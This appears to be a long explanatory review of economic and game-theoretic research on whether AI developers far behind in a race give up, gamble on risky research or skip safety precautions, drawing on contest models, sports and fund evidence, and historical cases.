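# Whether AI developers that fall far behind give up, gamble or cut safety corners

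## What a developer that is far behind can do

A handful of companies, along with the governments that back them or worry about them, compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The developer with the most capable technology at a given moment is the leader, and a developer that trails it is a laggard. Many proposals for safer development ask something of the leader. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for developers to slow their work on capabilities so that safety research could catch up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Gan (2026), starts from the industry's usual objection that a company that slows down may lose its place to a rival.

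That objection is largely about how a developer acts when it is far behind. If it would give up or continue carefully, the leader has room to slow down. But if it would abandon caution to catch up, a big lead could make everyone less safe.

A developer that is far behind has four options. It can quit, and perhaps build products on other companies' models. It can continue carefully with the same methods and tests, knowing that it will probably finish second or worse. It can take riskier research bets, for instance by devoting most of its computing power to an unproven design that will either put it ahead of the leader or produce nothing. Or it can skip safety precautions, for example by testing a model for a week instead of three months, moving safety researchers to capability work, or releasing a system before anyone has worked out what people might do with it.

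Finishing second is sometimes better than finishing first. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that a company entering a market late can free-ride on the front-runner's research and act with more information about the market and more certainty about regulation. Most places have few laws that would stop a developer from skipping precautions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models, but most such measures are still voluntary.

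Riskier research and skipped precautions differ in who is harmed when things go wrong. If a company spends its whole computing budget on a new design that fails, it loses a lot of money and perhaps its place in the race, while everyone else carries on. But when a company skips the tests that would have shown that its new system helps strangers break into power stations, the harm falls on the people who depend on those power stations, and every other AI company may suffer too.

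The distinction between gambling on research and cutting safety corners is not always clear. Gan considers training a stronger model with unknown properties dangerous in itself, so an ambitious research bet can also put outsiders at risk. And a company that skips precautions often suffers some of the harm itself, through lawsuits and a damaged reputation.

### The gap, the tradeoff, enmity and two kinds of failure

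The gap, or lead, is the difference in capability between leader and laggard. It can be measured in months (how long the laggard would need to reach the leader's present level) or in whatever units a model uses. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race between two states and combines computing power, research progress and national income into a single measure of the gap, which starts at zero for parity. How much the gap changes the odds of winning depends on the decisiveness of the race, meaning how surely the more capable competitor wins. When decisiveness is low, a weak competitor can beat a strong one by luck.

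The safety-performance tradeoff is the choice between spending effort on winning and spending it on preventing accidents. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) defines a competitor's performance as its capability minus its investment in safety, so each unit of safety investment lowers performance by one unit. That is probably too simple, but the tradeoff is easy to see in AI, where safety research uses the same chips as other work and so leaves less computing power for it. In Gan's baseline scenario, a company at full speed puts half its computing power into research on stronger models and 5% into safety research.

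Enmity measures how bad a rival's success is for a developer, from 0, where it is as good as the developer's own success, to 1, where it is as bad as a disaster. It therefore depends on how much the developer fears a disaster as well as on how much it dislikes its rival. Roussel and colleagues let the harm from losing control of an AI system exceed the value of winning. Suppose a state would gain nothing from a rival's victory and considers a disaster nine times as bad as its own victory would be good. Its enmity is only 0.1, because the rival's victory is nine tenths of the way from disaster to the state's own victory.

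A shared disaster harms every competitor, while a private setback harms only the project that caused it. As an extreme example of the fear of a shared disaster, Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the physicist Edward Teller's worry during the Second World War that a nuclear fusion reaction could ignite the atmosphere, killing Germans and Americans alike. Other models include private setbacks. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) simulate teams that move faster by ignoring safety procedures but may lose everything they have gained, while their competitors carry on. They also check a version in which others suffer too. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) include a similar private risk in a game for human volunteers in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

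### When shortcuts pay

A small calculation shows how much depends on these definitions. It has one leader, which works safely, and one laggard. For the laggard, winning is worth 1, the leader's safe success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity, and a shared disaster is worth 0. This scale is adapted from the model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). If the laggard works carefully, it wins with chance p. Shortcuts raise that chance to q but add a risk d of a disaster that hits everyone, whoever would have won.

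Careful work is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × (1 − e), which simplifies to 1 − e + pe. Shortcuts give the same expression with q in place of p, and the laggard collects it only if no disaster happens. So shortcuts pay if

(1 − d)(1 − e + qe) > 1 − e + pe

Suppose a laggard has a 2% chance of winning with careful work and a 20% chance with shortcuts, and enmity is 0.5. Careful work is then worth 0.51, and shortcuts are worth 0.60 before accounting for the risk of disaster. The laggard would accept a disaster risk of up to 15%. Roussel and colleagues assign racing that same risk, based on a rough reading of surveys of AI researchers, so a laggard with these odds would be indifferent between careful work and shortcuts.

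The laggard accepts a risk of up to about 58% if enmity is 0.9, but only up to about 2% if enmity is 0.1, as it is for the state that dreads a catastrophe.

How much the shortcuts help also matters. If they raise the laggard's chance only from 2% to 3%, with enmity back at 0.5, it accepts a disaster risk of about 1%. Whether 20% or 3% is the realistic figure depends on the gap. Emery-Xu and colleagues use a formula in which the odds of winning fall exponentially as the difference in performance grows. Under that formula, going from 2% to 20% means closing nearly two thirds of the gap, while reaching 3% means closing about a tenth. If performance grows steadily, a laggard two years behind would have to gain more than 15 months from its shortcuts to reach 20%, which seems like a lot to get from skipping tests.

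Now change one assumption and let failure hurt only the laggard's own project, so that the rival still wins. A failed shortcut then leaves the laggard with 1 − e, which is exactly what it gets from an ordinary defeat. The condition becomes

(1 − d)q > p

If a gamble would raise the laggard's chance of winning from 2% to 20% provided it didn't fail, the laggard accepts a failure risk of up to 90%. This limit no longer depends on enmity, because it is the same however strongly the laggard prefers winning to losing. The laggard would lose 98 times out of 100 anyway, so it has little to lose by wrecking its own project.

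In an intermediate case, a laggard's shortcuts endanger nobody until it takes the lead. For example, Emery-Xu and colleagues initially assume that only the winner can use the technology, so only the winner can cause the disaster. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* makes the danger depend only on the capability of the more advanced firm. In one equilibrium (a set of choices from which no competitor gains by changing its own choice alone), the follower races at full speed while the leader holds back and waits for it. The most risk a laggard accepts in this intermediate case is e(q − p)/q, or 45% in the first version of the example.

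The highest risk that the laggard accepts, when careful work gives it a 2% chance of winning, comes out like this:

| Chance of winning with shortcuts | Enmity | Shared disaster, whoever wins | Shared disaster, only if the laggard wins | Private setback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 | 15% | 45% | 90% |
| 20% | 0.9 | 58% | 81% | 90% |
| 3% | 0.5 | 1% | 17% | 33% |
| 3% | 0.9 | 7% | 30% | 33% |

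These figures show when a laggard takes shortcuts, but not whether it does so because it is behind. Testing that requires a comparison with a developer that is level with its rival. Shortcuts worth the same amount of performance raise the level developer's chance of winning from 50% to about 92%, by the same formula. If the disaster is shared, whoever wins, and enmity is 0.5, the level developer accepts a risk of up to 22%, compared with 15% for the laggard. At an enmity of 0.9, the level developer accepts up to 41% and the laggard up to 58%. If failure is private, the limits are 46% for the level developer and 90% for the laggard. So falling behind can make a developer more or less careful, depending on enmity and on whether failure is shared or private.

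Among other simplifications, the example holds the leader's conduct fixed, although a real leader might hurry when it sees a laggard cutting corners. It also assumes that the leader's success is safe. If the laggard instead sees a 20% chance that the leader's victory ends in disaster, and we keep enmity at 0.5 and the laggard's chances of winning at 2% and 20%, the limit rises from 15% to about 21%. Distrust of the leader's safety work therefore has the same effect as extra enmity, even between developers who bear each other no ill will.

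The example also leaves out quitting, because it treats staying in the race as free. A laggard that quits gets 1 − e when the leader succeeds. Careful work adds pe to that, which is 0.01 with the first set of numbers, so quitting is better than careful work if staying in the race costs more than 1% of what winning is worth. Frontier AI is expensive, so this cost could easily matter more than anything in the table.

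Much of the disagreement about laggards comes from differences in which of these assumptions people make. One view, common in the economics of contests, is that laggards give up. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) trace the study of discouraged laggards back to 1980s models of patent races, in which firms watch each other's progress. These models don't include a shared disaster, and laggards in them give up because their chance of winning is too small to justify the effort.

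Others expect laggards to gamble, either on unproven research or with everyone's safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a 10% or higher risk of losing control of an AI system if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In the terms of the example, the paper is claiming that enmity between states is high.

The danger may instead be greatest when a laggard is far enough behind to need shortcuts but close enough for them to work. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a laggard that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile to the leader, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. A more capable laggard in a bitter rivalry cuts corners.

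Finally, being behind may not be the main cause of carelessness. In Gan's model, three companies that are level with each other take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that outdoes the best human scientists. A common rule on how much computing power goes to research would extend this to 69 months. These numbers are illustrative, not a forecast. The companies hurry because each wants the prize and bears only part of the danger that its speed adds.

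## The case that a large lead makes rivals give up

Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, illustrates why laggards might give up with a race in which running is painful, and more so at higher speeds. A runner who starts well behind may decide that effort is futile and stop trying, which lets the leader finish at a comfortable pace. A runner may also give up against a rival who is much faster or wants the prize much more. Economists use the term "discouragement effect" for this drop in effort when competitors are unequal and the weaker one has little chance.

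The view that laggards give up is the most reassuring one, because it would leave the leader room to slow down. Formal work supporting it goes back more than forty years.

### The arithmetic of a lopsided contest

The simplest version is the Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock. Two rivals compete for a prize worth V to each. Each decides how much to spend, and neither gets its money back. The leader's spending is a times as productive as the laggard's, so if the leader spends x and the laggard spends y, the laggard's chance of winning is y/(ax + y).

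Each rival keeps spending until one more dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected winnings. For the leader, an extra dollar adds aVy/(ax + y)². For the laggard it adds aVx/(ax + y)². Both must equal 1, so x and y must be the same, and solving for them gives

x = y = aV/(1 + a)²

The laggard then wins with chance 1/(1 + a), and its expected winnings minus its spending come to V/(1 + a)².

| Leader's advantage (a) | Each rival spends | Laggard's chance of winning | Laggard's expected gain after costs |
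|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% of V | 50% | 25% of V |
| 10 | 8.3% of V | 9.1% | 0.8% of V |
| 100 | about 1% of V | about 1% | 0.01% of V |

The laggard doesn't spend more because it would lose money on average by doing so. Suppose the leader is ten times as productive and the laggard triples its spending, to 25% of the prize. If the leader doesn't react, the laggard's chance of winning rises from 9% to 23%, so it is paying 25% of the prize for a 23% chance of getting it.

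The laggard in this contest spends very little but never quits. Like the laggard in the earlier calculation, though, it would quit if it also had to pay a large enough fixed cost to take part. At a tenfold disadvantage, any fixed cost above 0.8% of the prize would make it quit, and the chips and data centres for a competitive AI model are a large fixed cost.

The leader cuts its spending by the same amount. *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (2024), which studies darts, gives the usual explanation, which is that the weaker player reduces effort, and the stronger player expects this and relaxes too. In a variant of this theory that the paper also covers, the weaker player tries harder against a moderately better opponent and cuts effort only when the opponent's advantage passes a threshold.

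A large gap may also be self-reinforcing. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) studies contests made up of many separate battles, such as a tug-of-war. If the rules let a frontrunner accumulate an advantage, the rivals' total effort stays below the value of the prize, even as the contest becomes very long. Winning early battles discourages the other side from fighting later ones.

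### When a small lead is enough

The Tullock contest has one round, but competitors in a real race watch each other and adjust. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models this kind of race and describes conditions under which an arbitrarily small headstart makes the rival drop out immediately, a more extreme result than Tullock's.

In their first model, two firms look for the same patentable discovery. A firm's chance of making it at any moment depends only on how long the firm has been doing research. Research loses money at first and becomes profitable later, and the patent is valuable enough to support one firm's research but not two. If both keep going, the firm with the head start will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a rival, and from then on it will never quit. The follower would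 then lose money by staying. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower leaves at the start, even if its chance of making the discovery is almost as good as the leader's.

The argument fails once the follower can overtake. In a second model, research has two stages. A firm with less experience can get lucky, finish the first stage early and sometimes push the former leader out. Depending on costs and the value of the patent, the follower may leave at once, stay for a limited time, or stay until somebody wins.

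A follower may also stay in the race because it doesn't know its rival's current position. In the third model, firms advance towards the patent in steps, and each learns of its rival's progress one period late. In each period a firm can stand still, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost of one. A follower two or more steps behind quits, and the leader continues at one step per period. When the firms are level and near the end, both take two steps per period.

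A leader can't predict whether a follower one step behind will quit or keep racing. Suppose a patent is worth 100, and a firm can take one step towards it for 10 or sprint two steps for 30. The leader needs one more step and the follower needs two. If the follower sprints while the leader takes a single step, they tie and each wins half the time. If both sprint, the leader wins and the follower loses its 30. In the only stable outcome, both randomise. The follower quits 60% of the time and sprints otherwise, and the leader takes the single step 60% of the time and sprints otherwise. The follower's average profit is zero.

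In the same model, raising the value of the patent makes level firms compete hard for longer but has no effect on a follower two or more steps behind. The sooner firms learn of each other's progress, the smaller the lead that makes the follower quit, until any lead is enough. AI companies often have internal models that outsiders haven't seen, so a laggard may not know how far behind it is, which by this logic gives it a reason to keep trying.

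A lead depends on more than distance from the finish. In Harris and Vickers's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), two players take turns advancing towards a finishing line. Who wins depends on how much each player wants the prize, how patient and efficient it is, and how far it has to go. A player that is further from the line can therefore still make its rival quit, because the rival knows that the keener player would outdo any reasonable effort it made. The winner often behaves exactly as if it were alone. An AI company two years behind but with a very rich and determined backer might not be the one that gives up.

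The 1985 model leaves out luck, and its result is weaker when progress is uncertain. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) adds that uncertainty. The leader still tries harder than the follower, and both try harder as the gap closes, but the follower doesn't necessarily quit. In Vickers's tug-of-war version, where the first player to get a certain number of stages ahead wins the prize, both sides make some effort until the end but compete vigorously only when they are close.

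All of this assumes that research is costly and that the winner takes the prize. Fudenberg and Koh drop both assumptions in their model of AI. Development has no direct cost, and each firm earns continuous profits that rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. A firm that is behind then has no reason to give up, and it races at full speed in both of the main patterns of play they analyse. Real AI companies fall between these two cases, since they earn money from second-best models but spend enormous amounts to build them.

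### Golfers, skiers and laboratory firms

The best-known field evidence comes from golf. In *Quitters Never Win*, Brown (2011) compared professional golfers' scores in tournaments with and without Tiger Woods, who dominated the sport in the early 2000s. When Woods played, the others scored about 0.2 strokes worse in the first round and about 0.8 strokes worse over the whole tournament, which is about 0.3% of the roughly 280 strokes that four rounds take.

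According to *Tiger Woods' superstar status hobbled the competition* (2011), a news release about the study, Brown estimated that Woods would have earned $48.4 million instead of $54.5 million between 1999 and 2006 if his rivals had played normally. She found no sign that they took more risks. Kellogg Insight, a business school magazine, reports that his rivals no longer played worse when Woods was in a slump. Brown takes this as evidence that they were responding to their chances of winning and weren't simply intimidated by him.

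Later studies have challenged this result, and *Do Tournaments with Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?* (Babington, Goerg and Kitchens, 2017) summarises two of the challenges. Guryan, Kroft and Notowidigdo used the tour's partly random pairing of players and found no evidence that golfers played worse when paired with Woods. They tested only the effect of playing beside him, so their finding doesn't rule out discouragement across the whole field. Connolly and Rendleman challenged Brown's result more directly, finding that it did not hold when they changed the sample, added missing tournaments, or allowed for shocks that affect everyone in the same tournament. Bad weather, for instance, can worsen a hundred scores at once, and treating those scores as independent observations makes a weak pattern look strong.

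Babington and colleagues then repeated Brown's analysis of men's golf and extended it to women's golf and to men's and women's alpine skiing, each of which had a dominant star. Their estimates for men's golf were similar to Brown's, but they could not rule out an effect of zero. They also found no reliable effect on highly ranked competitors in the other sports, and in women's skiing there were weak signs that low-ranked racers did better against the star. Some of the other studies they list support Brown's finding, including one in which star computer programmers had a similar effect on less skilled ones.

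Sport may be a poor place to look for rivals giving up. A professional golfer who has already travelled to a tournament gains very little by easing off, whereas an AI company saves billions of dollars by not trying. Golf scores also measure performance rather than effort, so a golfer could try less without the score changing much.

Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2001) tests the model from Harris and Vickers's paper of the same title in the laboratory, where spending can be measured directly. As predicted, level competitors invested more as they got closer to the end, though this may have come from a general tendency to invest more with progress. Contrary to the theory, leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and the race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap grew. Zizzo concluded that the evidence gave the theory only limited support.

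A newer experiment fits the theory better. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, randomly paired participants competed in races with no fixed end, some starting ahead and others behind. Average effort was highest when participants were level, lower among leaders and lowest among followers. Participants also invested more after a round in which they had benefited from spillovers, which are knowledge that leaks between competitors. That is relevant to AI, where laggards learn a lot from published research and other companies' products. Together, the two experiments suggest that people who fall behind ease off but are slower to quit than the theory predicts.

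### Germany's decision in 1942

Germany's uranium project looks at first like a weapons programme that gave up. The German army began coordinating research on nuclear fission in 1939. By early 1942 its ordnance officials had concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and they handed the research to a civilian council. In June the physicist Werner Heisenberg briefed Albert Speer, the armaments minister. Speer recalled in his memoirs that the physicists asked for surprisingly little money and, when he asked again about deadlines, said they could promise nothing for three or four years. By the autumn he had dropped the idea of a bomb, though modest work on a reactor continued. The United States went on to spend about $2 billion on its own programme.

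Discouragement in the contest theorists' sense doesn't explain this, because it requires a laggard to know that it is behind. German officials knew very little about the American effort, which was only beginning to build on a large scale in 1942, and many of the German physicists thought they were ahead. British intelligence secretly recorded ten of them at Farm Hall, an English country house, in August 1945, and several at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima.

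The Germans were competing against a deadline. If the war would be over before a bomb was ready, the bomb was worth nothing to them, whatever the Americans were doing. Fudenberg and colleagues mention a similar case, where a patent loses its value because a substitute will soon appear, and a follower that joins the race at all drops out after a certain time. Steel, labour and chemists were also scarce, and the army had other uses for them. Speer's memoirs aren't the most reliable source on his own decisions, but the reason he gives is consistent with the army's earlier one.

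Meanwhile, scientists in Britain and the United States worked harder because they feared that Germany was ahead. Neither side, then, fits the pattern of a laggard giving up, though the Americans had far more resources than a typical laggard and believed that they could lose the war if Germany built a bomb.

### What giving up depends on

That fear matters because the main condition for discouragement is that losing must be tolerable. In the Tullock contest, spending is proportional to V, the difference in value between winning and losing. At a hundredfold disadvantage, a laggard spends about 1% of V. But if enmity made both sides see losing as a catastrophe and so value victory 25 times as highly, the same laggard would spend about as much as an evenly matched rival spends on the original prize.

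The stepwise patent race gives a different answer. A follower two steps behind stays out however large the prize, because the leader can always see it catching up and stay ahead. Which version is closer to AI depends on whether a determined laggard can catch up. Vickers also analyses a race in which one player's only aim is to stop the other from winning, and finds that this aim gives that player a strategic advantage. A government that mostly wants to keep a rival from getting powerful AI might be harder to discourage than a company that wants profits.

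When second place is rewarding, rivals can more easily stop chasing the leader, but they may then compete with each other for second. Babington and colleagues describe a model by the economists Szymanski and Valletti, who imagine themselves in a race against Usain Bolt. They wouldn't bother to run for a single prize, but they would if there were also a prize for second. As Bolt becomes more dominant, the two weaker runners compete as if only the second prize existed. The larger the share that goes to first place, the less the weaker runners try. AI companies ranked second to fifth could likewise give up on catching the leader and still compete fiercely with each other for customers and investors.

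In these models, the leader also spends less because its lead allows it to, and it keeps the savings. The theory doesn't cover whether an AI company would put that money into safety research, new products or dividends.

Less effort also doesn't mean more care in the work that remains. The contest models include only one kind of effort, so they can't distinguish a trailing developer that trains fewer AI models from one that tests them less. Safety testing takes money and time, and a company that no longer expects to win may find it easy to cut. Even if the company cut everything equally, it would do less safety work. If it halved its computing power and kept the same share for safety research, it would do half as much of that research. Its AI models would probably be weaker and therefore less dangerous, but people would still be using them.

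## The case that trailing competitors choose riskier research

A competitor that is behind can change what it works on as well as how hard it works. Variance-seeking means choosing a research path with a wider spread of outcomes, such as an unproven design that may produce nothing, even if the average outcome is worse. Laggards have a reason to do this that leaders don't, because a laggard that makes normal progress will usually lose.

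### Two units behind

Suppose the leader finishes at a known point, and the laggard's possible results form a bell curve centred two units short of it. About two thirds of the results fall within one standard deviation of the centre. If the standard deviation is 1 unit, the laggard needs a result two standard deviations above average, which happens 2.3% of the time. If it is 3 units, the laggard needs a result only two thirds of a standard deviation above average, and wins 25% of the time. The wider curve also produces many terrible results, but these don't hurt the laggard if losing by seven units is no worse than losing by one.

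A laggard can improve its chance of winning by taking the risky path even if that path is worse on average. If the risky path reduces its average progress by one unit, the laggard still wins 16% of the time. The reduction would have to reach four units before the laggard's chance of winning was no better than on the safe path.

The chances of winning from other positions, against a rival that finishes at a known point, are:

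| Expected position | Spread of 1 | Spread of 3 | Spread of 3, one unit less progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units ahead | 97.7% | 75% | 63% |
| Level | 50% | 50% | 37% |
| 2 units behind | 2.3% | 25% | 16% |
| 5 units behind | under 0.0001% | 4.8% | 2.3% |
| 10 units behind | practically zero | 0.04% | 0.01% |

A developer that is ahead lowers its chance of winning by widening its spread, and a developer that is level gains nothing. So in this example the gamble is worth taking only because the developer is behind. But it helps little when the developer is far behind. A developer ten units behind wins less than 0.1% of the time even with the wide spread, and would need a spread of 15 to get back to 25%.

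The table leaves out the leader's reaction. *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Chen, Hughson and Stoughton, 2024) models competing fund managers who can each take as much risk as they like up to a limit, and only the one with the best final result wins. With two managers, the one who is ahead takes no risk in the last period and the one behind takes as much as possible. Without a limit, the trailing manager could raise her chance of winning to one half however far behind she was.

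With three or more managers, everyone takes maximum risk at first. In the last period, the leader plays safe only if her lead is large enough, because one of several rivals is quite likely to get lucky. The same pattern appears when results follow a bell curve. A leader two units ahead of one rival, whose results have a standard deviation of 3, wins 75% of the time by taking no risk and 68% by gambling as widely as the rival. Against five such rivals with independent results, the leader wins 23% of the time by taking no risk and 34% by gambling. There are more than two frontier AI companies, so a leader with a modest lead might take risks too.

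### Safe when ahead, risky when behind

In a longer race, a competitor can gamble repeatedly, and each result affects its later position. Anderson and Cabral's *Go for broke or play it safe?* (2007) analyses such a race between two players. The players' choices determine how much the gap between them fluctuates, but not its average direction. In the model, patient players play safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind.

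Each player earns a continuous payoff that rises with its position but has a floor and a ceiling, which helps explain the result. A player far behind is already near the floor, so it has little to lose by falling further and a lot to gain by catching up. A player far ahead is near the ceiling, so it has more to lose than to gain. Patience matters because the benefit of catching up may come long after the gamble. An earlier version, *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (Cabral and Anderson, 2004), also gives a condition under which both players take risks while they are close, so that one soon becomes dominant.

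Players in this model cannot quit. A laggard must choose between a safe and a risky way of staying in the race, and when it is very far behind the risky way is better, however slim its chances. If staying in had even a small cost, it might do better to leave, as in the Tullock contest with a fixed cost. The finding that laggards keep gambling however far behind they fall therefore depends on their being unable to quit. In models that allow exit, the danger can be greatest when the laggard is a middle distance behind.

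Some models of research competition also find that laggards take more risk. *R&D Competition when Firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) gives conditions under which the leader chooses a safe technology and the laggard a risky one. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, which models two firms and two stages of innovation, the follower invests less than the leader and is more likely to choose the riskier path.

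### Choosing a worse path because it is different

Choosing a different research path from the leader can itself be a gamble. In *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, Cabral (2000) models two players who each have a fixed research budget and a choice of two paths, one slightly more promising than the other. Each path has some probability of moving a player up one step. Players on the same path succeed or fail together, as when two laboratories looking for a better superconductor test the same ceramic, while results on different paths are independent.

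Suppose the better path succeeds 50% of the time and the other 45%. A laggard that copies a leader on the better path never catches up, because the gap never changes. If it takes the other path, the gap shrinks by a step 22.5% of the time, grows by a step 27.5% of the time, and otherwise stays the same. On average the laggard falls further behind, but it has a chance of catching up.

The leader wants to make the same choice as the laggard, since that protects its lead, while the laggard wants to make a different one. Neither can see the other's choice in advance, so both randomise, and the leader chooses the better path more often. The gap therefore tends to widen, even though both spend the same amount. Economists had previously attributed growing leads to leaders' greater effort, but Cabral's explanation doesn't need any difference in effort.

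The result doesn't hold if one path is much better than the other, because both players then choose it, and its main version applies only when the leader is far ahead. Cabral suspects that a laggard would do better if it could see the leader's choice before choosing. This may be relevant to AI, where some laggards read the leaders' publications and use their products.

He also considers the restriction to two players quite important, and compares the problem to sailing. In a race between two boats, the leader can copy every move of the one behind, but with more boats it can't copy them all. That suggests a laggard with an unusual approach has a better chance in a crowded field.

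### Weightlifters and fund managers

Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Risk-taking tournaments*, tested a simple version of the theory in a laboratory experiment. Two competitors chose at the same time between a safe and a risky strategy. According to the theory, the best choice depends on the size of any lead and on how closely the results of the two risky strategies are related. For example, if both depend on the same coin toss, a leader who also gambles can keep the lead whatever happens. Participants mostly behaved as the theory predicted.

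Weightlifting is a rare setting where researchers can see how much risk professionals intend to take, because athletes must announce each weight before they lift it. Only their best successful lifts count, so a heavier weight offers a better score but a higher chance of failure. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied 3,763 athletes at Olympic Games and at world and European championships between 1990 and 2006. Moving from first to sixth place raised the announced weight by 1.8 kg, half the average increase from one attempt to the next. Further down the ranking, announcements fell again, and below 17th place they were no riskier than the leader's. Genakos and Pagliero point out that catching up becomes less likely further down. This pattern fits the bell curve, where a competitor ten units behind gains very little by gambling,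 but it is hard to reconcile with a theory in which laggards gamble at any distance.

There is much more evidence on investment funds, but it is more contradictory. Investors put far more new money into the year's best-performing funds, and managers usually earn more when they manage more money. A manager who is behind in June may therefore have more to gain from a lucky second half than to lose from a bad one. Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, examined 334 growth funds from 1976 to 1991 and found that volatility tended to rise more in the second half for funds that trailed at mid-year than for funds that were ahead.

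Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, found that the pattern disappeared when he measured volatility with daily returns instead of monthly ones, and attributed the earlier result to biased monthly estimates. Schwarz (2012), in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, pointed out that ranking funds in June by their performance also partly sorts them by the risk they took before June. Unusual levels of risk tend to return to normal, so volatility can change in the predicted way even if no manager reacts to the ranking. After correcting for this, Schwarz still found that trailing managers took more risk.

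Using daily data from 1999 to 2022, Chen and colleagues found that both leading and trailing funds became more cautious in the second half of the year. Compared with funds in the middle, leading funds cut their annualised volatility by 0.421% and trailing funds cut theirs by 0.337%. Funds with the largest leads cut it most. Their model explains the leaders' caution but not that of the trailing funds, whose managers, they suggest, were afraid of losing their jobs. An AI company's executives and investors might similarly fear a spectacular failure, although nobody has tested this with these data.

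In some cases the leaders took more risk. Chen and colleagues cite a two-fund model by Taylor in which the leading fund takes more risk. Zhang, Ding and colleagues, in *Fund Family Tournament and Performance Consequences*, found that among British funds run by the same company, managers who were winning at mid-year tended to increase their risk more than those who were losing. *The who and how of hedge fund risk shifting* reports that hedge funds at the bottom of the mid-year ranking had second-half volatility 0.2% higher on average than those at the top, but also that the best performers raised their own risk. The evidence that leaders and laggards behave differently is fairly good, but the evidence that laggards respond to being behind by taking more risk is weaker, and the effects in funds are small.

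People can also be too cautious when gambling would improve their chances. In the experiment in *The Risk of Caution*, participants chose among hypothetical research proposals that a panel of scientists had scored. Most chose safer projects, even though much larger payments for the highest-scoring participants favoured risky ones. Ice hockey coaches seem to make the same mistake. A losing team can replace its goalkeeper with an extra attacker near the end of a match. According to Chicago Booth's *Why We Avoid ‘Sudden Death’ Situations*, the investor Clifford Asness and a co-author concluded that this can be a sound move and that teams often make it too late.

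### Risky research and skipped tests

The gambles in this literature mostly harm only the gambler. A weightlifter who fails a lift doesn't hurt the other lifters, and in Cabral's models the leader carries on as before when the laggard's research fails. A laggard will accept a far greater risk of a setback that harms only itself than of a disaster that harms everyone. The literature therefore supports the claim that laggards choose riskier research more directly than the claim that they neglect safety.

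These models don't include a choice about safety either. Cabral's laggard, for example, has a fixed budget but doesn't choose how much of it to spend on precautions. A real developer could try an unusual design and test it thoroughly, or copy the leader's design and hardly test it at all. Bold research is itself a safety problem only if the research is dangerous, as Gan assumes.

Skipping tests is also poorly suited to a developer that is far behind and needs a small chance of a very good result. It usually saves a little time and occasionally ends very badly.

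Competition for rank can also lead equally placed competitors, though, to take gambles with a high chance of a modest gain and a small chance of a very large loss. *Ranking games and gambling*, by Anderson (2011), a different Anderson from Cabral's co-author, models players who start level and can't see each other's results. In each period they choose whether to bet on moving one step up or down. In a two-player example with 20 periods and even odds, players keep betting while they are low and stop for good if they get six steps up, which produces this pattern of outcomes. Anderson applies the model to fund managers, whose clients would lose money in the bad cases, and he doubts that investors would want managers to gamble this way. An AI company that skips tests is closer to the fund manager than to the weightlifter, because other people bear part of the harm if it fails.

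## The case that states facing defeat gamble

A government that is losing a war risks its citizens' lives and property, much as a fund manager who chases a higher ranking risks the clients' money. Its leader may have personal reasons to take chances that the citizens would refuse. Political scientists use the term "gambling for resurrection" for taking a long shot because losing slowly and losing badly would hurt the decision-maker about equally.

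### When any defeat costs the leader the job

Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, give the best-known formal account. In their model, the head of state knows more than the public about how a war is likely to go. The public can't check the leader's judgement, so it judges the leader by results. A leader who expects to lose office after any defeat then has a reason to keep fighting even when peace would be better for the country.

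Suppose a country would lose territory and money worth 20 by making peace now. If it fights on, it has a 15% chance of losing nothing and an 85% chance of losing 60. It would lose 51 on average by fighting on, so it should make peace. But its leader keeps office only if the war ends without loss, and values keeping office at 100 and any other outcome at 0. Peace is then worth 0 to the leader and fighting on is worth 15, so the leader prefers to fight on.

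The leader's choice also depends on what happens to leaders who lose office:

| Leader's fate after a modest defeat | Leader's fate after a crushing defeat | Value of making peace | Value of fighting on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison (0) | Prison (0) | 0 | 15 |
| Quiet retirement (30) | Quiet retirement (30) | 30 | 40.5 |
| Quiet retirement (30) | Prison (0) | 30 | 15 |

A leader facing defeat makes peace only when a crushing defeat would be much worse for the leader personally than a modest one. Punishment doesn't make a leader careful if it is the same after every defeat, whether harsh or mild.

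Goemans (2000), in *War and Punishment*, argues that some wars drag on because of what leaders expect to happen to them personally. In his account, democracies tend to leave wars they are losing to satisfy the public, and dictators tend to do so to avoid being overthrown. Leaders of regimes in between, which keep much of the population out of power, see little risk in continuing.

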